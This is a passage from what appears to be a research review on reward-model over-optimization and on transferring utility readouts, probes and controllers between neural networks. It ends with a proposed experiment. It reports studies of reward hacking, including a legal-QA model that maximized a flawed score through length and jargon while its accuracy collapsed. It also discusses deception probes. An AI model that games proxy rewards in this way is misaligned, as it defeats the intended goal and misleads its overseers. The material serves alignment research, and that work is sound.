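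Broader data also has a benefit that doesn't depend on convergence. If the reference distribution includes more unusual states, the optimizer raises their probability by a smaller factor, so the same average error gives a tighter limit on harm.

However, even very broad data covers only what people have recorded or simulated, and an optimizer may combine treatments in a way that nobody has tried. Engineers also need a map most for such untried states. If they can feed the same sensor readings to the old model, they can apply the old utility function to its representation without a map. They need a map when the new model plans by imagining future states, because no readings of those states exist yet. They could test the map on imagined states by simulating the readings each state would produce and running the old model on them, but the test would be only as good as the simulator and the old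 model's accuracy on those states.

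## Error tails and experiments on optimizing learned scores

The accuracy figures in the last section are averages, but two scores with the same average error can lead an optimizer to very different choices. At the top of a ranking, the tail of the error distribution matters most, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Most of the evidence on tails comes from reward models, which score language models' responses.

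### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the score of a state is V + X, where V is its intended value and X is an independent error. If both are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 for V and 0.1 for X, then a state with score s has an expected intended value of s/(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.99s. This proportion stays the same however high the score is.

If the error instead follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails follow a power law, the highest scores consist mostly of error. This happens even though the error's standard deviation is still 0.1 and its average size falls from 0.080 to 0.064.

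| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with Student t error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.94 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 0.4 |

With the second kind of error, only about one state in a million scores above 6, so a test on a few thousand states would hardly distinguish the two scores.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The normal error above is about 40,000 times less likely to exceed 1.1 than to exceed 1, so a state reaches a high score far more easily through extra value than through extra error. The power-law error is only 3 percent less likely to exceed 10 than to exceed 9.9, so extra value hardly improves a state's chance of an extreme score, and an extreme score is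 weak evidence about the state's value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for an optimizer that accepts any state scoring at least t. If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and the value's tail is thinner by a factor that grows faster than t, the expected value of the accepted states returns to the unselected average as t grows. If the error's tail falls as fast as a normal distribution's and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. They call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although it means only that selection gains nothing in the limit. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

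### Useless and harmful over-optimization

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish selection that has become useless from selection that does harm, based on the correlation between score and value among only the top-scoring states. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation tends to zero and a strong one if it turns negative.

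| Intended value | Independent error | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Value keeps rising, and the correlation fades very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Value levels off, and the correlation is zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
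| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

In the exponential case, the value levels off near its maximum if the error is small. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the plateau is about 0.97.

Power-law errors do harm because the higher the threshold they must pass, the further they overshoot it on average. If the error's density falls as x⁻⁴, errors above a given threshold exceed it by half its size on average. A state of value 1 scores at least 10 only if its error is at least 9, and its average score is then 14.5. A state of value 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its average score is then 15. Among states that score at least 10, worse states therefore tend to score higher. In this model, even if score and value have an overall correlation of 0.99, the correlation is negative among the top 2 percent of scores.

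In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for best-of-N selection when the value has an upper limit. As N grows, the selected value approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, plateaus if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. The return can be slow. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, value rose and then fell for Student t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

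### Why a limit on divergence may not help

The Kullback–Leibler penalties common in language-model training are meant to keep a model close to the original, where the scores should be reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that these penalties can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed. For any score M and any limit on the divergence, however small, some distribution has an average score above M and stays within the limit.

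The proof works by moving a little probability onto very high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and a new distribution raises the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This adds at least about 10 to the average score. The new distribution's divergence from the original is roughly 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.0003 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the chance of a score above t were instead e^(−t), raising the chance of a score above a million to 10⁻⁵ would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

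The new distribution barely differs from the old one, so the expected value barely changes if value is light-tailed. This argument holds whether or not the error is independent of value. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead raises the expected value without limit.

The theorem establishes only that bad distributions exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training under a fixed penalty would more likely let both score and divergence grow, which might still produce real value. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a target. Capping the score would prevent the problem, but a cap can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

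Best-of-N is less exposed to heavy-tailed errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the average score under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but excludes power laws.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

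Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the paper also used a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33 for Llama, but Llama would almost never write it. A model that wrote it 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Best-of-N selection reaches that divergence only when N is about 1.7 million. The search therefore did not find the enormous scores at low divergence that the theorem requires.

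This is evidence that the scores are light-tailed, which makes light-tailed errors likely too. However, 16,000 samples would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million response. The tests also don't show whether the errors depend on value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they do, because independent light-tailed errors could not explain why other researchers saw true quality fall under optimization.

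### When errors depend on value

Even normally distributed errors can make selection fail if their size varies with value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for states with values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from states in that range, because no others have errors. The paper gives the limiting expected value as 0, but the limit is actually 1, because higher values within the range need less error to reach a given score. Either way, the optimizer passes over much better states.

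Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal and their standard deviation is largest at one true value, harder selection converges on that value, even if it is worse than average. A higher true value raises all of a state's possible scores by the same amount, but a larger standard deviation raises extreme scores by more the further out they are, and eventually this effect is larger. In six simulations, they made the errors largest for the worst states. In four of these, the true value of the selected state rose and then fell as N grew, in one case to below the level of random choice. A score that failed in this way could still rank 83 percent of pairs correctly.

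El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the damage can be unlimited if value has no lower limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value, but its tail is heavier for worse states. As selection tightens, the expected value of the chosen states falls towards minus infinity.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply similar reasoning to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both are normal. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

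N = exp[(μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)].

With a gap of 0.9 between the means and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, this is about 25,000 candidates. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.3, it is only 90. An engineer would therefore need to know the spreads very precisely to predict a safe N.

Yano and colleagues used highly rated reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had higher variance. In some settings, accuracy fell as N grew.

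### The first controlled experiments

The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure true quality as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

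The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Independent normal errors would give a straight line, αd, because the highest of N normal draws grows roughly in proportion to √(ln N). The terms with β therefore measure how far the real errors depart from that case. By the first formula, best-of-N loses its entire gain when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at 2 nats, or about 19 candidates, the gain would be gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates.

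Larger proxies had higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly with parameter count. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no comparably clean law for the amount of training data. Penalizing divergence did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes, the pattern was regular but depended on the optimization method, so a curve fitted to one method may not predict another's results.

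### Recent experiments

Huang and colleagues tested four reward models on tasks with checkable answers, such as the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, generated the responses. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, for best-of-8,192 and for the pessimistic algorithm described earlier, with its best β.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic algorithm |
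|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With OASST, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's score kept climbing. The better reward models still gave large gains at 8,192 candidates, so strong selection can still work with imprecise scores. But size did not reliably predict quality. On the harder MATH benchmark, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 42 percent with the 3-billion-parameter model but by only 22 percent with the 7-billion-parameter one. The difference between the two algorithms was often within statistical error.

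Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. When Eurus-RM-7B chose the response, accuracy was highest with two candidates and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three other reward models reduced accuracy from the second candidate on, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 candidates. One of these three was a Starling 7B model, from the same family as the one whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

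They also tested which measurements predict where a limit on N will help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy of the top-ranked responses scored 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which one can measure without knowing any right answers, reached only 0.36. So the shape of the score distribution alone is a poor guide to safety, but an ordinary accuracy test can still be informative.

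Reinforcement learning can go much further wrong when the score omits the actual goal. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-built score rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. During training the score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on test questions fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent, despite a penalty on divergence. Most of the fall came from missing answers. Responses grew until the length limit cut off the answer at the end, and the share with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 11 percent. The model got 66 percent of the remaining answers right, compared with 56 percent before training, but only about 35 remained. The experiment is weak evidence about small errors, because this score was never close to the intended goal.

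### Harmless and helpful errors

Optimizing an imperfect score can make task performance rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery as possible patterns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors help training.

They study policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest case, such a method strengthens a response in proportion to its current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the current average. The method therefore weakens a response whose reward is below the average, and exactly how wrong that reward is usually doesn't matter unless the response is actually the best one.

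Misrating a very rare response is also harmless for a while, because training seldom reinforces it, but the theorem guarantees this only briefly. For the water-supply map's one-in-a-million misread state, if each state's feature vector has length 1, the theorem limits the effect of the error to a shift of about 1 percent in the probabilities after one unit of training time. After two units, the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer constrains the effect.

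Errors in a score can help training when they underrate mediocre responses. Suppose the best response earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model starts out much more likely to give the mediocre one. Training on these correct rewards teaches the model to favor the mediocre response, and progress stalls there. If the score wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. They saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both.

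They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model to simulate the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A version of ranking accuracy that ignores some harmless errors usually had a higher correlation, but it also stayed below 0.4. Gui and colleagues got a more encouraging result for ranking accuracy with best-of-N, so how well a test predicts success seems to depend on the optimizer.

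The benefits that Shang and colleagues describe come from the path that training takes. An agent that picks the state with the highest translated utility gains nothing when the map underrates a mediocre state, but an agent trained with the translated utility as its reward may benefit from the same error.

### Errors of a translated utility

The heavy-tail theorems do not apply literally to a utility function that runs from 0 to 1, because no value error can exceed 1. The errors also can't be independent of value, because a map can't overrate a perfect state or underrate the worst one. Any errors at these extremes therefore reduce the gap between them.

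Selection can also favour contaminated supplies if the map's errors are larger for them than for clean ones, even when the errors average zero. The errors may be larger because contaminated supplies are rare in normal operation, and the evidence in the last section suggests that maps are often less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Optimization can work without independence if the states follow a normal distribution and the utility function and both maps are linear, because the translated and intended utilities are then jointly normal. A state whose translated utility is k standard deviations above average has an expected intended utility ρk standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities. A correlation of 0.9 would preserve 90 percent of the gain at any N. This fails if a planner proposes states from outside the distribution or if the utility function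 has a sharp threshold.

Limits on divergence are still a weak safeguard when utilities are bounded, as the water-supply map showed earlier. A system that picked the misread supply 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved normally would diverge from normal operation by only 0.08 nats. Choosing the better of two random supplies takes more than twice that divergence.

The fitted curves and accuracy figures from these experiments do not carry over to a translated utility function. Reward models learn from judgements of quality and can pick up the judges' biases, such as the preference for long answers that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Engineers fit a translation map to representations without using the utility function, so there is no particular reason to expect the map to acquire such biases, or to be especially accurate where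 its errors would affect utility. None of these experiments optimized a translated utility function, so its errors at the top of the ranking still need to be measured.

Gui and colleagues' method could make that measurement, because it depends only on how a score ranks states. They plot average true value against a state's percentile in the ranking, and prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if this curve falls somewhere. For the water-supply map, the curve rises to 0.9 and then drops to 0 in the top millionth. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead measures how densely responses cluster near the maximum score. This requires no knowledge of true value, but it can't distinguish an excellent supply from a misread one. Engineers would have to work out the correct translations of the highest-ranked states to see the drop in the curve. Even then, a curve that rises throughout a pool of 10,000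 states is no evidence about the best of a million.

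## Experiments on reusing one model's readouts and controllers in another

Nobody seems to have translated a utility function between neural networks and then optimized it, but researchers have transferred simpler components. They train a classifier, an output layer or a driving controller on one network's representations, freeze it, and run it on another network's representations through a fitted map. These experiments test whether the translation is good enough for the component that uses it, which the accuracy scores for vec2vec and similar maps do not measure.

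The answer depends on which errors the component is sensitive to. Suppose the old model has a linear readout, which scores a state x as w·x for a fixed list of weights w, and the map is T(y) = My + b. The translated score is then

w·(My + b) = (Mᵀw)·y + w·b,

which is just another linear readout, now in the new model, with weights Mᵀw and a constant. An error in the map changes the score only through its component along w. A map can therefore misplace states by a large distance and leave the score intact, or be accurate on the whole and still spoil it.

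### Reading one language model through another's output layer

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested affine maps (linear maps plus a constant shift) between the final hidden states of different language models. In the simplest test, they trained a linear classifier on one embedding model's vectors. They then fitted a map from a second model's vectors to the first model's, using the same training texts, and ran the unchanged classifier on the second model's mapped vectors for the test texts.

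In 15 of the 16 main comparisons, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. In the other, which involved sorting questions by type, it fell from 97.0 to 91.2 percent. An appendix reports a fall from 87.9 to 61.3 percent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but this is probably an artefact, because elsewhere the paper gives the untranslated accuracy for the same embedding model as 62.4 or 59.1 percent.

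They also checked whether the classifier's confidence still distinguished familiar texts from unfamiliar ones after translation. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets a lower confidence score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. For encyclopedia entries, AUROC stayed at about 0.97. For the question classifier, it fell from 0.95 to 0.80 with one pair of models and rose from 0.74 to 0.92 with another. In the worst case it fell from 0.37 to 0.09, so the translated classifier was nearly always more confident about the unfamiliar texts. Engineers who want to use such a detector to reject states outside the map's range would need to test it on their own pair of models first.

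Gorbett and Jana then fitted the map on unrelated text (Wikipedia and film reviews) and ran the same classifiers. The ranges below cover three pairs of models.

| Task | Accuracy without translation | Map fitted on unrelated text | Same, plus 128 examples from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries by category | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
| News by topic | 92–93% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| Questions by type | 95–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |

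They conclude from these scores, which are far above chance, that the relationship between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. But the error rate rose from about 1 percent to between 20 and 46 percent on the encyclopedia entries, which were only ordinary text of a different kind. An optimizer may move much further from the data used to fit the map.

### Generating text, and why strong-to-weak transfer works

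In a harder test, one model processed a prompt, and the map translated that model's final hidden state for another model's frozen output head, the layer that scores every possible next token. The system added the highest-scoring token to the text and repeated the process up to 128 times. Gorbett and Jana fitted these maps by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on 4,000 examples, matching the two models' tokens by their position in the text.

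Results varied widely across 34 pairs of chat models. Language-model judges gave the best 11 pairs between 3.9 and 4.7 out of 10, compared with about 6.5 to 7.1 for large models on their own. The worst pairs produced incoherent text. Success depended on whether both models split text into the same tokens. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the share of matching tokens had a correlation of 0.90 with quality. But matching tokens did not guarantee success, since Llama 3.2 1B scored only 1.8 through the head of Llama 3 8B, which uses the same tokenizer. A readout that gives a whole response one score doesn't output tokens, so mismatched tokenizers may matter less for it, although they still make it harder to pair up the two models' states when fitting the map.

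On 100 multiple-choice exam questions, the direction of transfer made a large difference.

| Model that reads the question | Model that supplies the output head | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |
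| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 270M | 58% | 22% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 270M | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 58% | 20% |

The combined system never did better than the model that processed the question. That model has already computed its answer by the final layer, and the borrowed head only converts it into tokens. A weak model's head can do this for a strong model, but a stronger head can't supply information missing from the model it is attached to. This is encouraging for value transfer, because a new model is usually stronger than the one it replaces. However, each head had a close counterpart in the other model because both models learned to predict tokens, and a utility function may not have such a counterpart.

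Maps between layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the models gave an accuracy of zero, and Gorbett and Jana infer that only the output stage is compatible. This inference is doubtful because they sent the translated middle-layer states straight to the output head, skipping the remaining layers, and the second model's own middle-layer states might have failed the same test.

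Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, let the receiving model's remaining layers finish the computation, and the combined models still predicted text fairly well. The advantage of strong-to-weak transfer became less clear. Starting in GPT-2 Medium and finishing in GPT-2 Small gave a prediction loss of 3.35 (lower is better), compared with 3.08 for the reverse and 3.07 for the small model alone. A pair of small Pythia models showed the same pattern, but with two Gemma 2 models, starting in the stronger one was better. The receiving model's own strength also matters when it has to finish the computation from the translated state.

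### Othello models

Board games offer a cleaner test because anyone can check what a state means. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models to predict Othello moves and aligned their final-layer states. With paired data, they matched states from the same point in the same game, across 1,000 games, and fitted a rotation by Procrustes alignment. Without pairs, they used adversarial training followed by similar refinement. The average cosine similarity between aligned states was 0.69 to 0.93 with pairs and 0.73 to 0.97 without.

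The unpaired map was sometimes much better than the paired one, which is odd because knowing the correct pairs should help. For the models Bart and Mistral, the unpaired map reached 0.97 on synthetic games, compared with 0.79 for the paired map. Both procedures refit the map to pairs they select for being close together, so the scores may partly measure how close the matches are instead of whether they are correct.

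Othello also gives an example of the reflection problem. Turning the board through 180 degrees changes neither the rules nor the starting position. If players choose their moves at random, every game is as likely as its rotated version, so an unpaired map could match each position with the rotated one. A utility function that valued one corner would value the opposite corner after being transferred through that map.

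Yuan and Søgaard measured only how similar the models' representations were and did not run any component of one model on another's translated states. The models they aligned were each trained on 20,000 games but still proposed illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time on synthetic games, so similar representations do not guarantee that either model has learned the game well.

### Probes and steering directions

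Researchers often look for a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a concept such as truthfulness. They can use the direction to probe the model, by measuring how far a state lies along it, or to steer the model, by adding it to a state to change what the model does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, transferred probing and steering directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used affine maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts, at a layer a little under halfway through each model.

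The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes, even though the maps explained only 13 to 47 percent of the variation in hidden states on the texts about these concepts. On neutral text, the maps explained 48 to 70 percent. A probe can therefore transfer well through a poor map, as the formula at the start of this section allows. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which covers six models from four families, also reports that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer.

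These percentages make the transfer look better than it is, because the original probes were close to perfect. If transfer lowers the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.91, the probe keeps 87 percent of its above-chance performance. But suppose the scores of true and false answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and engineers set a cut-off that accepts only one in 1,000 false answers. The original probe then accepts about 33 percent of true answers, and the transferred one about 12 percent. The loss is greatest among the highest scores, which are the ones an optimizer uses.

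Steering directions transferred less well than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, keeping 44 to 93 percent of their effect. Even within one model, the best probe for truthfulness was a weak steering direction. Steering along it changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering along the difference between the average true state and the average false one, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. An optimizer that pushes a state along a linear readout's direction raises the score as fast as possible, but may do much less to improve the quality the score is supposed to measure.

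Transfer can also work for some concepts and fail for others. Chen and colleagues took directions that make one size of Gemma 2 answer in a particular European language and transferred them to another size. The directions worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. In GPT-2, features that respond to the structure of a sentence transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to its meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Utility functions depend mostly on meaning, so how well features transfer on average is weak evidence of how well the few that a given function uses will transfer.

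Other studies report similar successes on ordinary inputs. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describe steering larger models with directions from smaller ones. In *Rift* (2026), deception probes trained on one model family had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 on others, although the signal depended partly on how the researchers elicited the lies. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes fitting a rotation on some concepts and steering with others, a precaution that a test of value transfer should also include.

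### Controllers

A controller is harder to transfer than a classifier because its mistakes can accumulate. A mistranslated state leads to a bad action, which leads to another state that the map may translate even worse. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025), Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues connected one game-playing agent's image encoder to another's controller. They fitted an affine map on pairs of frames showing the same situation, which they obtained by changing the colours or replaying the same actions. The earlier method *R3L* (2024) instead required agents to learn a shared form of representation during training.

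In a racing game, the combined agents scored about as well as agents trained as a whole. An encoder trained on green backgrounds and a controller trained on blue ones scored 829 with the map and −4 without it. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the combined agent in the corresponding test with white backgrounds scored 19 with the map and −413 without it, while an agent trained as a whole scored 221. Yet matched frames had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.99 across the two games. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that landing is sensitive to small misalignments because a slight deviation can end in a crash. The earlier bound on regret also implies that a map error of the same size does more harm where value changes more steeply.

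Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, updated the perception network of a simulated self-driving car but kept its old controller. They compared two maps between the old and new representations: a linear map fitted by least squares to 2,048 pairs, and a small convolution trained so that the old perception decoder would label the scene correctly. The driving score, which combines progress along a route with penalties for collisions and other violations, was 98.6 before the update.

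| Change to the perception network | No map | Linear map fitted to vectors | Convolution trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting point | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Different sensor setup | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Training on real roads instead of simulated ones | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

Li and colleagues attribute the convolution's success to its greater expressiveness. However, the trained convolution is also an affine map, so its success may instead come from training on labels. If so, engineers transferring a utility function might do better to fit the map to what the function depends on than to match all coordinates equally. The drawback is that a map trained on labels does more than translate between the models. When the network trained on real roads labelled simulated scenes through its own decoder, the overlap between predicted and correct regions was only 0.18. Through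 the convolution it was 0.50, so the map had probably learned something about the simulator.

Translation quality was only roughly related to driving performance. With the linear map, the overlap was higher after the change of training data (0.39) than after the sensor change (0.31), but the driving score was lower. All the driving tests used one kind of scenario, a right turn and a merge into dense traffic.

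### How hard anyone optimized the transferred scores

The experiments evaluated the classifiers and probes on test sets, and the controllers in the situations that arose as they acted. If a classifier keeps its accuracy under these conditions, it has passed a test that the water-supply map would also pass.

| Study | Component moved | Pressure on the transferred score | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
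| Gorbett and Jana | Classifiers | None | Correct labels |
| Gorbett and Jana | Output heads | Choice of the top-scoring token at each step | Exam answers, judges and human raters |
| Yuan and Søgaard | None | None | None beyond cosine similarity |
| Chen and colleagues | Probes and steering directions | A push of preset size | Correct labels, language of the responses |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Probes and steering directions | A push limited by its side effects | Correct labels, changes in the model's predictions |
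| Ricciardi and colleagues | Game controllers | None through the map | Game score |
| Li and colleagues | Driving controller | None through the map | Driving score |

Text generation comes closest to optimization, because the system picks the best of many thousands of tokens at every step. But it chooses among the outputs for a given state rather than searching for states that the map translates into high scores.

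Researchers have optimized reused rewards, but without translating hidden states between models. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) used a reward model trained on one image generator's latent representations to guide the training of a larger generator. The two generators share a latent space, and the paper does not claim that such a reward model would work in a different latent space. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports reinforcement learning in one language with a reward model trained on another, and *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) proposes learning a reward that engineers can combine with different pretrained models.

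*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used a linear reward head on the language model Gemma 2 to pick the best of eight responses by Qwen2.5 7B to each of 1,000 prompts, then checked the choices independently with two other reward models. But Gemma 2 processed the text of the responses, so the head was not applied to Qwen's hidden states.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to combine a translated value readout, strong selection and an independent measure of the outcome, although each of these exists separately. For example, *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a linear reward model that uses a language model's hidden states to choose among its answers.

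1. Train a linear value readout on the hidden states of an old model A, using tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems.
2. Fit a map from a new model B to A on ordinary text, without value labels, and keep some kinds of task out of the fitting data.
3. Sample a large pool of responses from B for each problem, and select the response with the highest translated score among N candidates, for N from 1 to 10,000.
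4. Select from the same pools with the original readout, after running A on the text of each response.
5. Measure the true value of all the selected responses with hidden tests that played no part in training or selection.

Step 4 separates the map's errors from the readout's. If both selections get worse as N grows, the readout causes at least part of the decline. If only the translated selection gets worse, the map causes it. Running A on the same text also gives a value error for each response, which is the translated score minus the original readout's score. This calculation uses A's own representation as the correct translation, as the accuracy tests for vec2vec do.

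The results can be compared with the jointly normal case from the last section. In that case, if the original readout's score has a correlation of 0.9 with true value and the translated readout's score has a correlation of 0.7, the translated readout should get 78 percent of the original's gain at every N. If the measured share shrinks as N grows, the map's errors are more harmful at the top of the ranking than their average size suggests.

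The researchers would then sort the value errors by how rare a response's hidden state is in the fitting data and by how much is at stake. Most failures on ordinary programming tests are equally bad, so the problems should include some where a bad program merely stops and others where it deletes a user's files. The researchers should also record the sign of each error, since overrating a destructive program is the dangerous mistake.

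N also has to be large enough for the candidates to include rare errors, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes for exploits. If one in 1,000 of B's responses is a destructive program that the map overrates, a pool of eight candidates will include one less than 1 percent of the time, while a pool of 3,000 will include one about 95 percent of the time. Pools of this size are feasible, since Yano and colleagues used larger ones.

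A second stage could test the translated score on more than what B would have written anyway, either by training B with the score as its reward or by searching directly for hidden states with high scores. The search would be the harsher test, but its results would be harder to check, because a hidden state that no text produces has no counterpart in A.
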